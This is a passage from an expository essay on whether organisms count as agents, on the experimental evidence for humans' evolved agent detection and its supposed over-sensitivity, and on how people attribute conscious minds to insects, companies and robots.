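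This criticism affects some of the four accounts more than others. Millikan could agree with nearly all of it, since DiFrisco and Gawne also trace biological goals to selection. She would disagree with them largely about whether to use the word "agent". Van Hateren would dispute that selection alone gives organisms goals, but he proposes a mechanism for what else is needed and does not treat agency as a basic force. DiFrisco and Gawne are less critical of self-maintenance. They grant that cells maintain themselves through interdependent processes, and object only that biologists can explain those processes without mentioning agency. That is true, but a definition of agency, like a definition of poison, does not have to introduce a new cause.

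The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar reply in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He accepts that anyone who thinks agency is an alternative to mechanism has a lot to prove. He defends the more modest claim that agency is a real property of organisms that arises from mechanisms and evolution and itself needs explaining. He points out that photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, yet nobody concludes that biologists should stop talking about it. He also thinks that "adaptation" explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. Evolution explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether this fox will give up or which way the hare will turn. That depends on how hungry the fox is, how tired the hare is and how each weighs its situation. Ball hopes that a theory of agency would describe what such decisions have in common, in foxes and perhaps in bacteria.

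Ball argues convincingly that agency is real, but not that the idea is useful. DiFrisco and Gawne pair selection with mechanisms, which would include the fox's hunger and its brain, and never claimed that selection alone predicts a chase. Ball also overstates their position when he says that they count only humans as cognitive, since they allow that other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates, may be too. They asked for an example of research that the idea of agency makes possible and ordinary biology does not. Ball describes what a theory of agency might achieve, but he does not yet have such a theory.

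In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two requirements that separate these issues. An account of agency should identify where agency belongs among the causes of things, and it should show that some explanations require agency. The self-maintenance account has a good answer to the first, but DiFrisco and Gawne say nobody has met the second.

The concept of agency might still be useful without being indispensable. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they may leave something out. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, go further, proposing to judge talk of goals by experiment, including by whether it leads to the discovery of new capabilities.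 Such experiments are the right way to answer the charge that talk of goals is unproductive. But if the idea of a goal helped predict what a tissue can do, that would support using the idea without settling whether the tissue has a goal.

The philosopher Samir Okasha takes a more measured view than either side. He distinguishes two reasons for calling organisms agents. One is to bring out what sets organisms apart from other biological things, such as genes. The other is that treating an organism *as if* it were an agent can help biologists understand its evolved behaviour, without committing them to thinking that it is one. He also distinguishes four concepts of an agent: minimal, intelligent, rational and intentional. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss 2024) describes the two extremes. A minimal agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal, while agency in the fullest sense expresses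 a prior mental intention. Okasha thinks the appropriate concept depends on the reason for using it. A biologist who asks what a rational animal would do in a bee's position can learn something about bees without crediting them with reasoning. Like DiFrisco and Gawne, however, Okasha worries that the same behaviour is usually compatible with many different goals.

DiFrisco and Gawne also think the idea of biological agency persists because humans are too quick to see purposes. They think biologists see agents in cells for the same reason that people watching a film of moving triangles say one is chasing another. Ball objects that the viewers are not really wrong, because somebody did plan the triangles' movements and the viewers detected that agent but put it in the wrong place.

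## Whether humans evolved to detect agents, and to over-detect them

Humans may have evolved to detect agents quickly, from an early age and partly without learning. They may also have evolved a bias towards false alarms, detecting agents where there are none. Either could lead people to see a chase in a film of moving triangles. Evidence that detection is quick does not show that it is biased, because a quick detector can still raise few false alarms. Experiments support quick, early detection fairly well but give little support to the bias.

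### A film of two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. According to Gordon and Hobbs (2017), Heider and Simmel showed the film to three groups, totaling 114 undergraduate women at Smith College. They asked one group to write down what happened and another to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. The third group saw the film backwards.

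The group given no hint is the most informative. All but one of its 34 members described the shapes as living beings, usually people. The women whom Heider and Simmel asked about the characters also agreed closely. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a teaching page that compares old and new answers, 97 per cent of them called the large triangle aggressive or a bully, and 75 per cent called the disc frightened or timid.

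The viewers were responding to particular features of the movement. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite later experiments in which changing or removing any one of the agent-like cues stopped people from seeing the shapes as agents, or left them struggling to interpret the film.

Heider and Simmel's experiment shows that adults easily see agents in movement alone, but not that they evolved to do so, because the viewers had spent about twenty years watching people. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2005) found that German adults and Shuar villagers in Amazonian Ecuador could recognize chasing, fighting and courting from movement alone. This makes it unlikely that people learn the skill from cartoons, but they could still learn it from the people and animals that everyone grows up around.

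### Infants

Infants have had less time to learn than adults. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), used habituation, in which an infant watches a scene repeatedly until it loses interest. The experimenter then changes the scene and measures how long the infant looks, assuming that infants look longer at what they did not expect.

In their animation, a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. A control group of infants saw the same jump, but the barrier was not in the way, so the jump had no apparent point. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed both groups the old jump and a new, straight approach. Infants who had seen the circle jump over the barrier looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them, while the control infants did not. The infants in the main group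 seem to have expected the circle to take the most direct route available.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can take Dennett's intentional stance, since they can judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper from the same research programme, reports similar findings in nine-month-olds but draws a more cautious conclusion. It distinguishes two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's state of mind. The paper argues that infants start with explanations by result and only later extend them into explanations by belief and desire. If so, an infant can recognize that something has a goal without crediting it with a mind.

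Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that infants are more likely to attribute goals to things that propel themselves, but that they also attribute goals when they have no direct evidence of what caused the motion.

Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey tested a different cue, prompt responses to the infant's own behavior, in *Whose Gaze Will Infants Follow?* (1998). They introduced 12-month-olds to an unfamiliar object covered in brown fur, which had a face for some infants but not for others. For some, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved, while for others the beeps and flashes were unrelated to their behavior. The object then turned to one side. Infants tended to look in the direction it had turned if it had a face or had responded to them, but not if it was faceless and unresponsive.

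Infants are more selective when they watch an object respond to somebody else. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, describe an experiment in which an actor talked to a furry box, which answered in beeps that rose and fell like speech. Infants of 12 to 13 months then followed the box's "gaze". Well-timed responses had less effect when they were not part of something like a conversation. Beier and Carey (2013) conclude that infants use a separate process for interactions they only observe, and that this process takes context into account.

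These findings fit the idea that infants evolved to look for agents, but they do not rule out learning. By their first birthday, infants have spent a year with adults who respond to their noises and walk around furniture. They could have learned that things that respond are worth watching, and that people usually take a short route around obstacles. To rule out learning, an experimenter would have to keep an infant from seeing anything that moved, which nobody could do to a child.

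### Chicks and newborn babies

Giorgio Vallortigara and his colleagues hatch chicks in darkness so that they can control what the chicks see first. Elena Mascalzoni, Lucia Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) showed newly hatched chicks an animation in which one object started moving by itself and hit a second object, which then moved off. When the chicks could later approach either object, they preferred the one that had started by itself. The preference disappeared when a screen hid the start of that object's motion, so it must have depended on seeing the object start to move.

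In an earlier experiment, Vallortigara, Regolin and Fabio Marconato (2005) showed moving dots to chicks that had never seen anything before. The chicks preferred dots that marked the joints of a walking animal to dots that moved in other ways. They were attracted to the walk of a cat as well as that of a hen.

These results are the clearest evidence that a brain can respond to self-started or animal-like movement without having learned to, because the chicks had no visual experience to learn from. They don't establish this for humans, since the ancestors of humans and chickens separated more than 300 million years ago and the ability might have evolved in birds alone. However, Francesca Simion, Regolin and Hermann Bulf (2008) found that two-day-old babies, who had seen very little and presumably no hens, looked longer at dots that moved like a walking hen than at dots that moved randomly.

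The chicks' behaviour does not fit very well with the usual explanation that agent detection evolved to avoid predators, since the same preference could lead a chick towards a cat. The preference more likely helps the chick find its mother, because the first large thing that moves near a hatching chick is usually a hen. Human babies also need to find the people who will feed them. Selection may therefore have favoured early detection of agents because some agents are helpful, and the skill need not have originated as a defence against predators.

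### Attention to animals

In *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise* (2007), Joshua New, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby tried to separate the effects of evolution from those of learning in adults. They alternated two photographs of a natural scene that differed in one object, with a brief blank in between, and asked participants to find the change, which is surprisingly hard. Participants noticed changes to people and animals faster and more often than changes to plants, buildings or tools.

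The most important comparison was between animals and vehicles. People were better at noticing animals, even though wild animals hardly ever threaten a modern student. Anyone who crosses roads, by contrast, has practised watching for cars for years, and their life may depend on it. If people learned to attend to whatever matters in their own lives, they should have been best at noticing vehicles. New, Cosmides and Tooby took the result as a sign that attention still follows the priorities of our ancestors.

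Thomas Hagen and Bruno Laeng (2016) cast doubt on this result by replacing the animals in the original scenes with artefacts in exactly the same positions. The advantage moved to the artefacts, so the animals may simply have stood where any change was easy to see. Even if the effect is real, children learn a great deal about animals from pets and picture books, so this is the weakest evidence for an evolved ability. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, cite other studies in which adults, children, infants and monkeys found threatening things, such as snakes, faster than harmless ones. But this speed might come from recognizing a snake's shape rather than detecting an agent, and someone can find snakes quickly without ever mistaking a rope for one.

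### How to measure a bias

A single false alarm does not show a bias, because nobody detects agents perfectly. Psychologists therefore distinguish between how well someone can tell agents from other things and which answer that person favours when unsure.

Suppose Anna and Ben each watch 200 noisy clips, half of which contain a walking figure. Anna reports a figure in 60 of the 100 clips that have one and in 20 of the 100 that do not. Ben reports a figure in 80 and 40. Let H be the proportion of figures someone detects and F the proportion of empty clips in which they report one. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero, so that z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.2) about −0.84. The two standard measures are

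sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Anna and Ben both have a sensitivity of about 1.1, so they are equally good at telling the clips apart. But Anna's bias is about +0.3, which means she tends to answer "nobody there", while Ben's is about −0.3, which means he tends to answer "somebody there". Anna has 40 misses and 20 false alarms, and Ben has the reverse. If humans have a hyperactive agency detector, most people should have a negative bias, as Ben does.

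Laboratory experiments may test for an evolved bias more fairly because a miss harms nobody, though one might object that this removes any reason to expect a bias. Maij and colleagues, crediting Ryan McKay, point out that anyone would be cautious when one mistake is worse than the other, whereas an evolved bias should remain when neither matters.

### Six experiments with frightened students

Maij and colleagues measured this bias in six experiments with 233 people, mostly students in Amsterdam. They also tried to frighten participants, because defenders of the hyperactive detector expect threats to make it more sensitive.

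| How they induced threat | Comparison | What people had to detect | People recruited | General tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of snakes, lions, guns and knives | Pictures of skydivers and fireworks | Walking figure | 30 | "No agent" |
| The same pictures | Pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walking figure | 33 | "No agent" |
| Horror music | Neutral music, same people | Walking figure | 31 | "No agent" |
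| Horror music | Neutral music, different people | Walking figure | 63 | "No agent" |
| Horror music | Neutral music, same people | Intentional movement of shapes | 45 | "Intentional", slightly |
| Dark basement in virtual reality | Desert in virtual reality | Voice in noise | 31 | "No agent" |

The walking figure consisted of 12 white dots at the joints of an invisible person, among 48, 96 or 192 other moving dots. In half the clips, the experimenters scrambled the 12 dots so they formed no figure. In the voice experiment, participants listened to bursts of white noise, half of which contained a man's voice saying a Dutch number.

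Participants generally favoured "no agent" in all five experiments that asked them to detect a person, and threat did not significantly change the bias in any of the six. In the voice experiment, more noise made people more inclined to say that nobody was there, which is the opposite of what an over-sensitive detector should do. (The paper's general discussion describes the effect of noise the other way round, so this detail needs care.)

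The results on threat are weaker than the results on the general bias. The second set of pictures made people no more anxious than the pictures of toilets did. The basement raised average anxiety from 1.8 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, but students wearing a headset know that nothing in the basement can hurt them. The threat also had nothing to do with the task, which was to listen for Dutch numbers. Most of the experiments had about 30 people, so Maij and colleagues could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. People who are afraid of a real danger, in a forest for example, might still show a bias.

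They also note that participants reported an agent in 26.1 per cent of the trials without one, which they take as support for the idea that humans easily detect agents in ambiguous material. But the false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that the detector is hyperactive, because that depends on how the false alarms compare with the misses. Anna, for example, had false alarms in 20 per cent of the empty clips and still leaned towards "nobody there".

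The exception is the experiment with moving shapes, which resembled Heider and Simmel's. Participants saw intention in 96 per cent of the clips made to look intentional, 10 per cent of those in which shapes bounced like billiard balls, and 55 per cent of those in which shapes moved at random. Perhaps the bias concerns intentions rather than bodies, as the scholar of religion Anders Lisdorf has suggested. However, Maij and colleagues warn that the overall bias was close to zero. The "random" shapes also never touched, because they would then have seemed to pass through each other. A viewer might reasonably have thought that they were avoiding each other.

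### Seeing what one expects

People sometimes report many agents that are not there. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment by Marc Andersen and others in which participants walked through a virtual-reality forest and looked for other beings. The experimenters told some participants that they had a 5 per cent chance of meeting one and others that they had a 95 per cent chance, but the forest was empty. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but their expectations made a bigger difference.

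People's expectations can explain this without any bias. Suppose a dark shape in the mist is twice as likely to appear if somebody is there as if nobody is. By Bayes' rule, someone who first thought the chance of an agent was 5 per cent should raise it to about 10 per cent, and someone who first thought it was 95 per cent should raise it to about 97. If the second person reported an agent when nobody was there, the error would come from the expectation the experimenters had given them.

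Andersen (2019) generalizes this explanation using predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when they fail. When the senses are unreliable, as in mist, the brain relies more on its predictions. On this theory, people see agents where they expect them and have no general tendency to see too many.

Experiments with sound support him. Willard and Russell-Wilks describe a study in which people listened for voices in noise. Participants had no overall tendency to hear too many. Those told to expect many voices had more false alarms, and those told to expect few had more misses. If people's agent detection were hyperactive, telling them to expect few voices should not suppress it so easily.

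Expecting danger seems to affect agent detection less than expecting an agent to be present. *Revisiting feeling of threat and agency detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024), a preregistered virtual reality study, did not find that people who expected dangerous agents were more likely to detect agents that were not there. The study tested the effect of danger more directly than Maij and colleagues' basement experiment, because the danger came from the agents themselves.

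Expectation may also explain some older results that seem to show a bias. Maij and colleagues cite studies in which people reported faces in 30 to 40 per cent of images of pure noise. In one such experiment, Reinecke and colleagues explain, the researchers had suggested that faces or letters might be present. Participants who trusted them had good reason to look for faces and to count ambiguous patterns as faces.

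### Faces in clouds

Illusory faces, such as those people see in clouds and electric sockets, are the best-known evidence for over-detection. Willard and Russell-Wilks do not deny that they are common, but answer that people correct the mistake very quickly. They cite Susan Wardle and colleagues (2020), who recorded brain activity while people looked at objects that seemed to have faces. At first the brain responded to these objects much as it does to real faces, but within about 250 milliseconds it treated them more like ordinary objects.

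A person can flinch within a quarter of a second, so this finding does not show that the first response was unbiased. A defender of the hyperactive detector could say that a good safety device should behave this way, with an initial false alarm followed by a rapid check. But the correction makes it harder to explain lasting beliefs about agents by illusory faces. Seeing a face is also not the same as detecting an agent. Even small children know that a doll is not alive, however human it looks, and people who see a surprised face in an electrical socket do not treat the socket as an agent.

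### Whether the hypothesis can be saved

Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that almost 30 years of research have produced no evidence for hyperactive agent detection, which is slightly too strong. Szymanek and colleagues call the experimental evidence inconclusive. Maij and colleagues found that people who see the world as dangerous were more inclined to detect agents than others, and they cite an experiment in which frightening pictures led anxiety-prone people to hear speech that was not there. But these results concern differences between people, and nobody has shown that humans in general over-detect agents.

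The philosopher A. R. Atkinson defended the hypothesis in 2024 by separating its use in explaining how religion began from its use in explaining how religious people keep their beliefs, for example by hearing a spirit in a creaking house. He thinks that critics have rejected it as an account of how religion began because of evidence about how beliefs persist. He also thinks that both uses are supported because failing to notice a real agent is more harmful than perceiving one that isn't there.

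Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers did understand the difference. In their view, researchers failed to find any bias towards detecting agents and then turned to the persistence of belief to rescue the hypothesis. They add that the argument from costs cannot support either use of the hypothesis without evidence that the bias exists.

Atkinson is right that the two uses need different evidence. If believers hear spirits because they already believe in them, that doesn't explain how anyone first came to believe in spirits. But an evolved bias should not have vanished once religions existed. Unless selection has since removed it, people today should still have it, and students are as suitable to test as anyone else. Researchers can use the argument about the relative harm of misses and false alarms to decide what to look for, but as the rustle calculation showed, it favours false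 alarms only for some combinations of risk and harm.

Justin Barrett himself has pointed out, with Jonathan Lanman, that when trees rustle, people usually dismiss the impression that an agent is there rather than invent a spirit. Willard and Russell-Wilks argue from this that most of the explanation must lie in what makes people keep and develop a few of these impressions. They also doubt that belief in gods requires a mistaken sighting, since many gods have no body that anyone could think they had seen.

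### Minds as explanations

Willard and Russell-Wilks's own theory starts from people's wish to explain important events. When people lack a good physical explanation, they use a familiar one, that somebody wanted the event to happen. A village that does not understand a storm may decide that the storm, or someone who controls it, is angry. This also gives the villagers something to do, since they may be able to calm an angry being. Willard and Russell-Wilks think the wish to influence events is a second motive for ascribing minds. They mention loneliness as a third, but think it matters less for religion.

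On this theory, ascribing a mind takes effort. Detecting that something is pursuing a goal may be quick and easy, but working out what it believes is slow and distracting. Ian Apperly and colleagues (2006) found that adults with no reason to keep track of another person's false belief were slower to answer questions about that belief than about the facts. Someone running from a predator has no time to work out what it believes and, as Willard and Russell-Wilks observe, doesn't need to.

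Their most vivid example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard pointed out that termites had eaten the supports. The Azande already knew this, but they used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell at that moment and on those people. They had correctly identified the physical cause, so their belief did not come from a false alarm in perception.

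The theory also explains why people now invoke gods less in some parts of life. Most people now explain disease by germs and rain by physics. According to research that Willard and Russell-Wilks cite, rainmaking rituals in China declined because people had adopted a different view of what causes rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed. If people believed in a rain god simply because their perception was over-sensitive, they should go on detecting one however much meteorology they learned.

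Some of the evidence fits Guthrie's theory equally well. A survey of ethnographic records from 114 societies found that people give supernatural explanations more often for natural events, such as storms and disease, than for social events, such as war. Willard and Russell-Wilks would say that people lack explanations for natural events, whereas a war already has human causes. Guthrie could say that people over-detect agents in nature, while a war involves many real agents.

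The claim about effort may also hold only for beliefs, and not for wants and fears. Apperly's experiment concerned false beliefs, which are hard to keep track of, whereas Heider and Simmel's viewers saw fear and aggression in cardboard shapes with no apparent difficulty. Willard and Russell-Wilks answer that the viewers did not literally think the shapes were alive and, like Ball, say that the viewers were detecting the mind of the person who made the film. That is a good reason not to count the film as a false alarm, but it does not show that the ascription took effort.

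A more basic limit is that Willard and Russell-Wilks don't explain where the concept of mind comes from. They explain why people extend it from humans to storms, but assume that people already apply it to humans. A villager who explains a storm by anger, for example, must already know what anger is.

### The origin argument without the bias

If humans detect agents quickly but have no bias towards false alarms, the second step of the argument from evolved heuristics needs revising. Selection would have favoured fast detection from a few cues, but not necessarily with many mistakes. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the animals that left the most descendants may have been those that could tell an agent's rustle from other rustles, rather than those that were easily frightened.

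Guthrie's and Barrett's explanations depend much more on the bias. They wanted to explain why people believe in agents that do not exist, and for that they needed false alarms. Without the bias, people would still sometimes mistakenly detect agents, but we would have no reason to think these mistakes were common or convincing enough to account for religion everywhere.

The concept of an agent need not have come from false alarms, since a skill that usually picks out real agents is at least as good a source for it as one that often goes wrong. The infant studies suggest that an early concept of an agent might be of a thing that pursues goals by efficient means and responds to what others do. But children need not acquire ideas in the same order as our ancestors did, and no experiment on living infants or chicks can show how a concept developed over thousands of generations.

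These findings and arguments do least to explain the step from detecting agency to attributing a mind. A detector for self-started movement could serve a chick well for its whole life without giving it any concept of belief. Humphrey's account of primates who must predict their rivals offers a reason to develop that concept, and it doesn't depend on a bias toward over-detecting agents. At an intermediate stage, a creature expects others to pursue goals but does not consider what they think. A one-year-old who expects a circle to take the shorter route may be at that stage, and may not attribute any thoughts or feelings to the circle.

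## Whether seeing an agent leads people to see a conscious mind

Adults often go further than the one-year-old and attribute feelings to an agent. Heider and Simmel's viewers described the disc as frightened, as well as saying where it went. If people usually assume that anything that acts is conscious, ordinary thought favours the consciousness view. Experiments provide some evidence that people assume this when they have to answer quickly. When people have time to think, they often say that something decides, plans or sees but feels nothing.

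### Arico and colleagues' model

John Stuart Mill thought that people work out by analogy that others have minds. A woman knows that a burn hurts her and makes her pull her hand away. She sees a man with a similar hand do the same, and concludes that he is in pain. Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, propose a faster process that does not require any comparison with oneself:

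1. Something displays a simple feature, such as eyes, a distinctive way of moving, or responses to what others do.
2. The viewer automatically classifies it as an agent.
3. This classification disposes the viewer to ascribe conscious states to it, such as pain or anger.
4. Slower, deliberate thinking may then overrule the disposition.

These cues resemble those in Susan Johnson's work with infants, which Arico and colleagues also discuss. "Agent" here names a mental category. Someone might classify a toy dog with glass eyes as an agent, though philosophers would not say that it acts.

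Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, separate two claims in the model. The first is that people who classify something as an agent typically feel a quick inclination to ascribe conscious states to it. The second is that people typically feel this inclination *only* if they have classified the thing as an agent. Together, the claims imply that people usually come to see something as conscious by classifying it as an agent.

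Slower thinking can overrule the inclination, so people's answers alone might not reveal it. Arico and colleagues therefore also measured how long people took to answer. Participants had to say as quickly as possible whether various things, including insects, plants, vehicles and natural objects that move, had properties such as feeling pain, happiness or anger. Insects have eyes, move distinctively and react to their surroundings, so people should classify them as agents. Someone inclined to say that an ant feels pain, but who believes that ants feel nothing, has to resolve the conflict before answering no, so she should take longer to deny that an ant feels pain than to deny that a car does.

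As predicted, participants ascribed conscious states to insects more often than to plants, vehicles or moving natural objects. They were also slower to deny such states to insects than to vehicles or moving natural objects. However, Björnsson and Shepherd report that participants were slow to deny them to plants too. A plant has no eyes and seldom moves visibly, so the model does not explain this delay. Perhaps people hesitate over anything alive, which would also explain the delay for insects without any role for agency.

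Some questions are also harder than others. Biologists disagree about whether insects feel pain, but not about whether cars do. Someone who stopped to think about what she knew about ants would answer slowly even if she felt no inclination to say yes. The experiment also used the delays as its evidence that people had classified something as an agent, so it could not show separately that the classification came first and caused the inclination to say yes.

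There is better evidence that particular cues matter. In four studies, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (*Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*) found that people were more likely to ascribe mental states, including consciousness, to humans, animals, robots and animations that moved at about human speed. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study in which machines that looked more human seemed to have more of a mind, but only once they had features such as eyes and a nose. These results fit the model, but they fit Mill's analogy at least as well, because human speed and facial features both make a thing resemble a human. Moving slowly does not make something less of an agent, as in the case of a snail crawling towards food.

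### A humanoid without free will

Björnsson and Shepherd looked for a link between agency and consciousness in people's considered answers. They described a humanoid machine that behaved almost exactly like a human. Some participants read that the machine was deterministic, so the same inputs would always produce the same behavior, while others read that the same inputs could produce different behavior. Earlier studies had found that people are less willing to attribute free will or responsibility to something they think is deterministic. If people connect this kind of agency with consciousness, they should also be less willing to call a deterministic machine conscious.

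In two of the three experiments, other participants read that scientists could predict the humanoid and so control it, or that they could not. Everyone then rated their agreement that it was probably conscious, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The averages were:

| Description of the humanoid | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.54 | 2.71 | 3.08 |
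| Not deterministic | 4.17 | 3.98 | 3.71 |
| Controllable | 3.22 | – | 3.56 |
| Not controllable | 3.72 | – | 3.38 |

Determinism lowered the ratings every time, but its effect shrank from 1.6 points to 0.6. Controllability made no significant difference. Even when the humanoid was not deterministic, the average answer was close to neutral, so most people were not convinced that a machine that behaved almost exactly like a person was conscious.

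In the third experiment, Björnsson and Shepherd also asked about free will, deliberate choice, moral knowledge and moral responsibility. Their statistical comparison suggested that determinism affected ratings of consciousness through one or more of these. They acknowledge that participants may have had trouble with the complicated statements, or may have pictured the deterministic humanoid as simplistic. If they pictured it that way, its simplicity could have lowered the ratings, whatever they thought about its freedom. The experiments also concern a much richer kind of agency than a bacterium's, so someone could think that free choice requires consciousness but that swimming towards sugar does not.

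The same comparison gave strong evidence that participants' views about the humanoid's consciousness influenced whether they explained its behaviour by beliefs and desires, and strong evidence against a direct influence in the other direction. Searle would have expected this, since he thought nothing incapable of consciousness could really have a belief, although people do talk freely about the beliefs of companies.

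### Companies that decide and a robot that sees red

In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People found it natural to say that a company decides, wants or believes something, but odd to say that it feels joy or pain (summarized in Mind Hacks, *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness*, 2008).

Knobe and Prinz took this as a sign that people have a separate way of thinking about conscious states. But people could also work out the answers from what companies can do, without any concept of phenomenal consciousness, because they know that a company has a board that votes and no nerves that could hurt. They may also be speaking loosely, since a sentence like "the sun went down" can sound natural to someone who does not think it is literally true.

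The philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In one story Jimmy picked out a box of the right colour, and in another it received an electric shock. Sytsma (2013) reports in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that people with little or no training in philosophy tended to agree that Jimmy saw red but deny that it felt pain.

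Philosophers usually put seeing red and feeling pain in the same class, because there is something it is like to do either. Sytsma and Machery argued that ordinary people would treat the two experiences alike if they had the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they apparently do not have it. If so, people might link agency with pain or emotion without having any view about consciousness in general.

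Sytsma later suggested that the difference arises because people think of a colour as belonging to the box and a pain as belonging to an injured body. They therefore think the red is there for Jimmy to see, but they don't believe that a robot's body has any pain in it to feel.

Jimmy is also a problem for Arico and colleagues. It moves around and responds to its surroundings, and in a later study it had a face with changing expressions, yet people still denied that it felt pain. Fiala, Nichols and Arico (2014) answer in *You, Robot* that people judge robots by the same two processes they use for everything else. These cues may well incline someone to say that Jimmy is in pain, but she then has time to remember that robots are not supposed to feel anything.

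Sytsma has evidence that people think carefully about Jimmy. In some of his studies with Machery, participants took a short test of whether they resist tempting wrong answers, and in another they read the story in print so poor that they had to slow down. Most participants who did better on the test, and most who read the poor print, still said Jimmy saw the colour. He concludes that his findings about considered judgement are compatible with Arico and colleagues' claims about quick judgement.

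That is probably right, but it makes the model hard to test. If deliberate thinking can overrule the inclination whenever people deny that an agent has feelings, then their considered denials are not evidence against the model. The case for it then depends mostly on reaction times, and the reaction times for plants are a problem for the model.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols also doubted that people really think the robot Jimmy sees. They suspected that participants might have said so only because they had no other way to report that Jimmy had registered the colour. The researchers let people choose from a list that included "detected green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". With these options, 7 of 25 people (28 per cent) chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of 28 (57 per cent) said the same of Timmy, a normal human.

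Sytsma points out that the figure for Timmy is peculiar, because a man who can pick out the green box by its colour has obviously seen green. He suspected that the wording and order of the list had discouraged people from saying so. When he repeated the experiment with more people, 42 per cent said that Jimmy saw the colour. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half did. The proportion rose again when he moved that statement to the top of the list, and again when he then removed "detected". Björnsson and Shepherd still call his results ambiguous, since they stay fairly close to half. People clearly resist saying that a simple robot feels pain, but they are divided over whether it sees.

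### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner looked for a more general pattern. They asked people to compare 13 characters on 18 mental capacities, such as feeling hunger and making plans. The characters included adults, an infant, a fetus, a dog, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a sociable robot with a movable face. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) report in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* that more than 2,000 people responded.

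Gray and her colleagues used principal component analysis, which reduces many ratings to a few underlying scores that account for most of the variation, and found two such scores. They called one "experience", which covers capacities such as hunger, pain and joy, and the other "agency", which covers planning, self-control and similar capacities. Babies and animals were rated as having a good deal of experience but little agency, and God as having agency but little experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the robot was rated as having moderate agency and little experience.

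People appear to separate acting from feeling, as they do with companies. In Overcoming Bias' *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that respondents may have been right about Kismet, which could do very little. He expects that people would rate the capable robots of fiction highly on nearly everything, because "If it quacks like a mind, its a mind." Björnsson and Shepherd's humanoid partly tests this prediction. It could do almost everything humans do, and people still gave it neutral ratings at best.

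Takahashi and colleagues repeated the survey with 500 people in Japan, who rated seven targets: an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. Their results also show how much the two scores overlap. The table gives some of the "loadings", which measure how strongly each rating goes with each score on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
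|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 0.89 | −0.07 |
| Pain | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Hunger | 0.68 | −0.57 |
| Planning | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Memory | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Consciousness is related to the experience score and almost unrelated to the agency score, which supports the separation between experience and agency. But planning and memory are also more strongly related to the experience score than to the agency score. All 18 capacities have a loading of at least 0.62 on the experience score, so it looks more like a measure of how much mind people see in a target overall. It accounts for 63 per cent of the variation, compared with 12 per cent for the agency score. People who credited a target with planning therefore usually credited it with feelings too, and the separation between the two is a smaller pattern within this larger one.

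The Japanese respondents' ratings gave robots and supercomputers higher agency scores than adult humans. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may ascribe more agency to artificial things than Westerners do. Another possible explanation is that higher ratings for hunger and pain lower the agency score, so a supercomputer scores higher because people don't think it gets hungry. The comparison with the earlier survey is also uneven, because that survey asked about the robot Kismet rather than a supercomputer.

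### Body, heart and mind

Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the two dimensions describe how people tell beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life. A survey that includes beings as different as God and a frog will inevitably bring out the differences between them. In some of their studies, Weisman and her colleagues instead had each person judge a single thing, such as a beetle or a robot, and looked at which capacities people tended to ascribe together.

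They found three groups. "Body" covers sensations such as hunger and pain, along with starting one's own behaviour. "Heart" covers emotions such as pride and embarrassment, along with self-restraint. "Mind" covers remembering and reasoning, along with seeing and hearing. Each group contains some of what Gray and her colleagues called experience and some of what they called agency. The three groups fit the answers about Jimmy much better than two dimensions do, because they separate seeing from pain.

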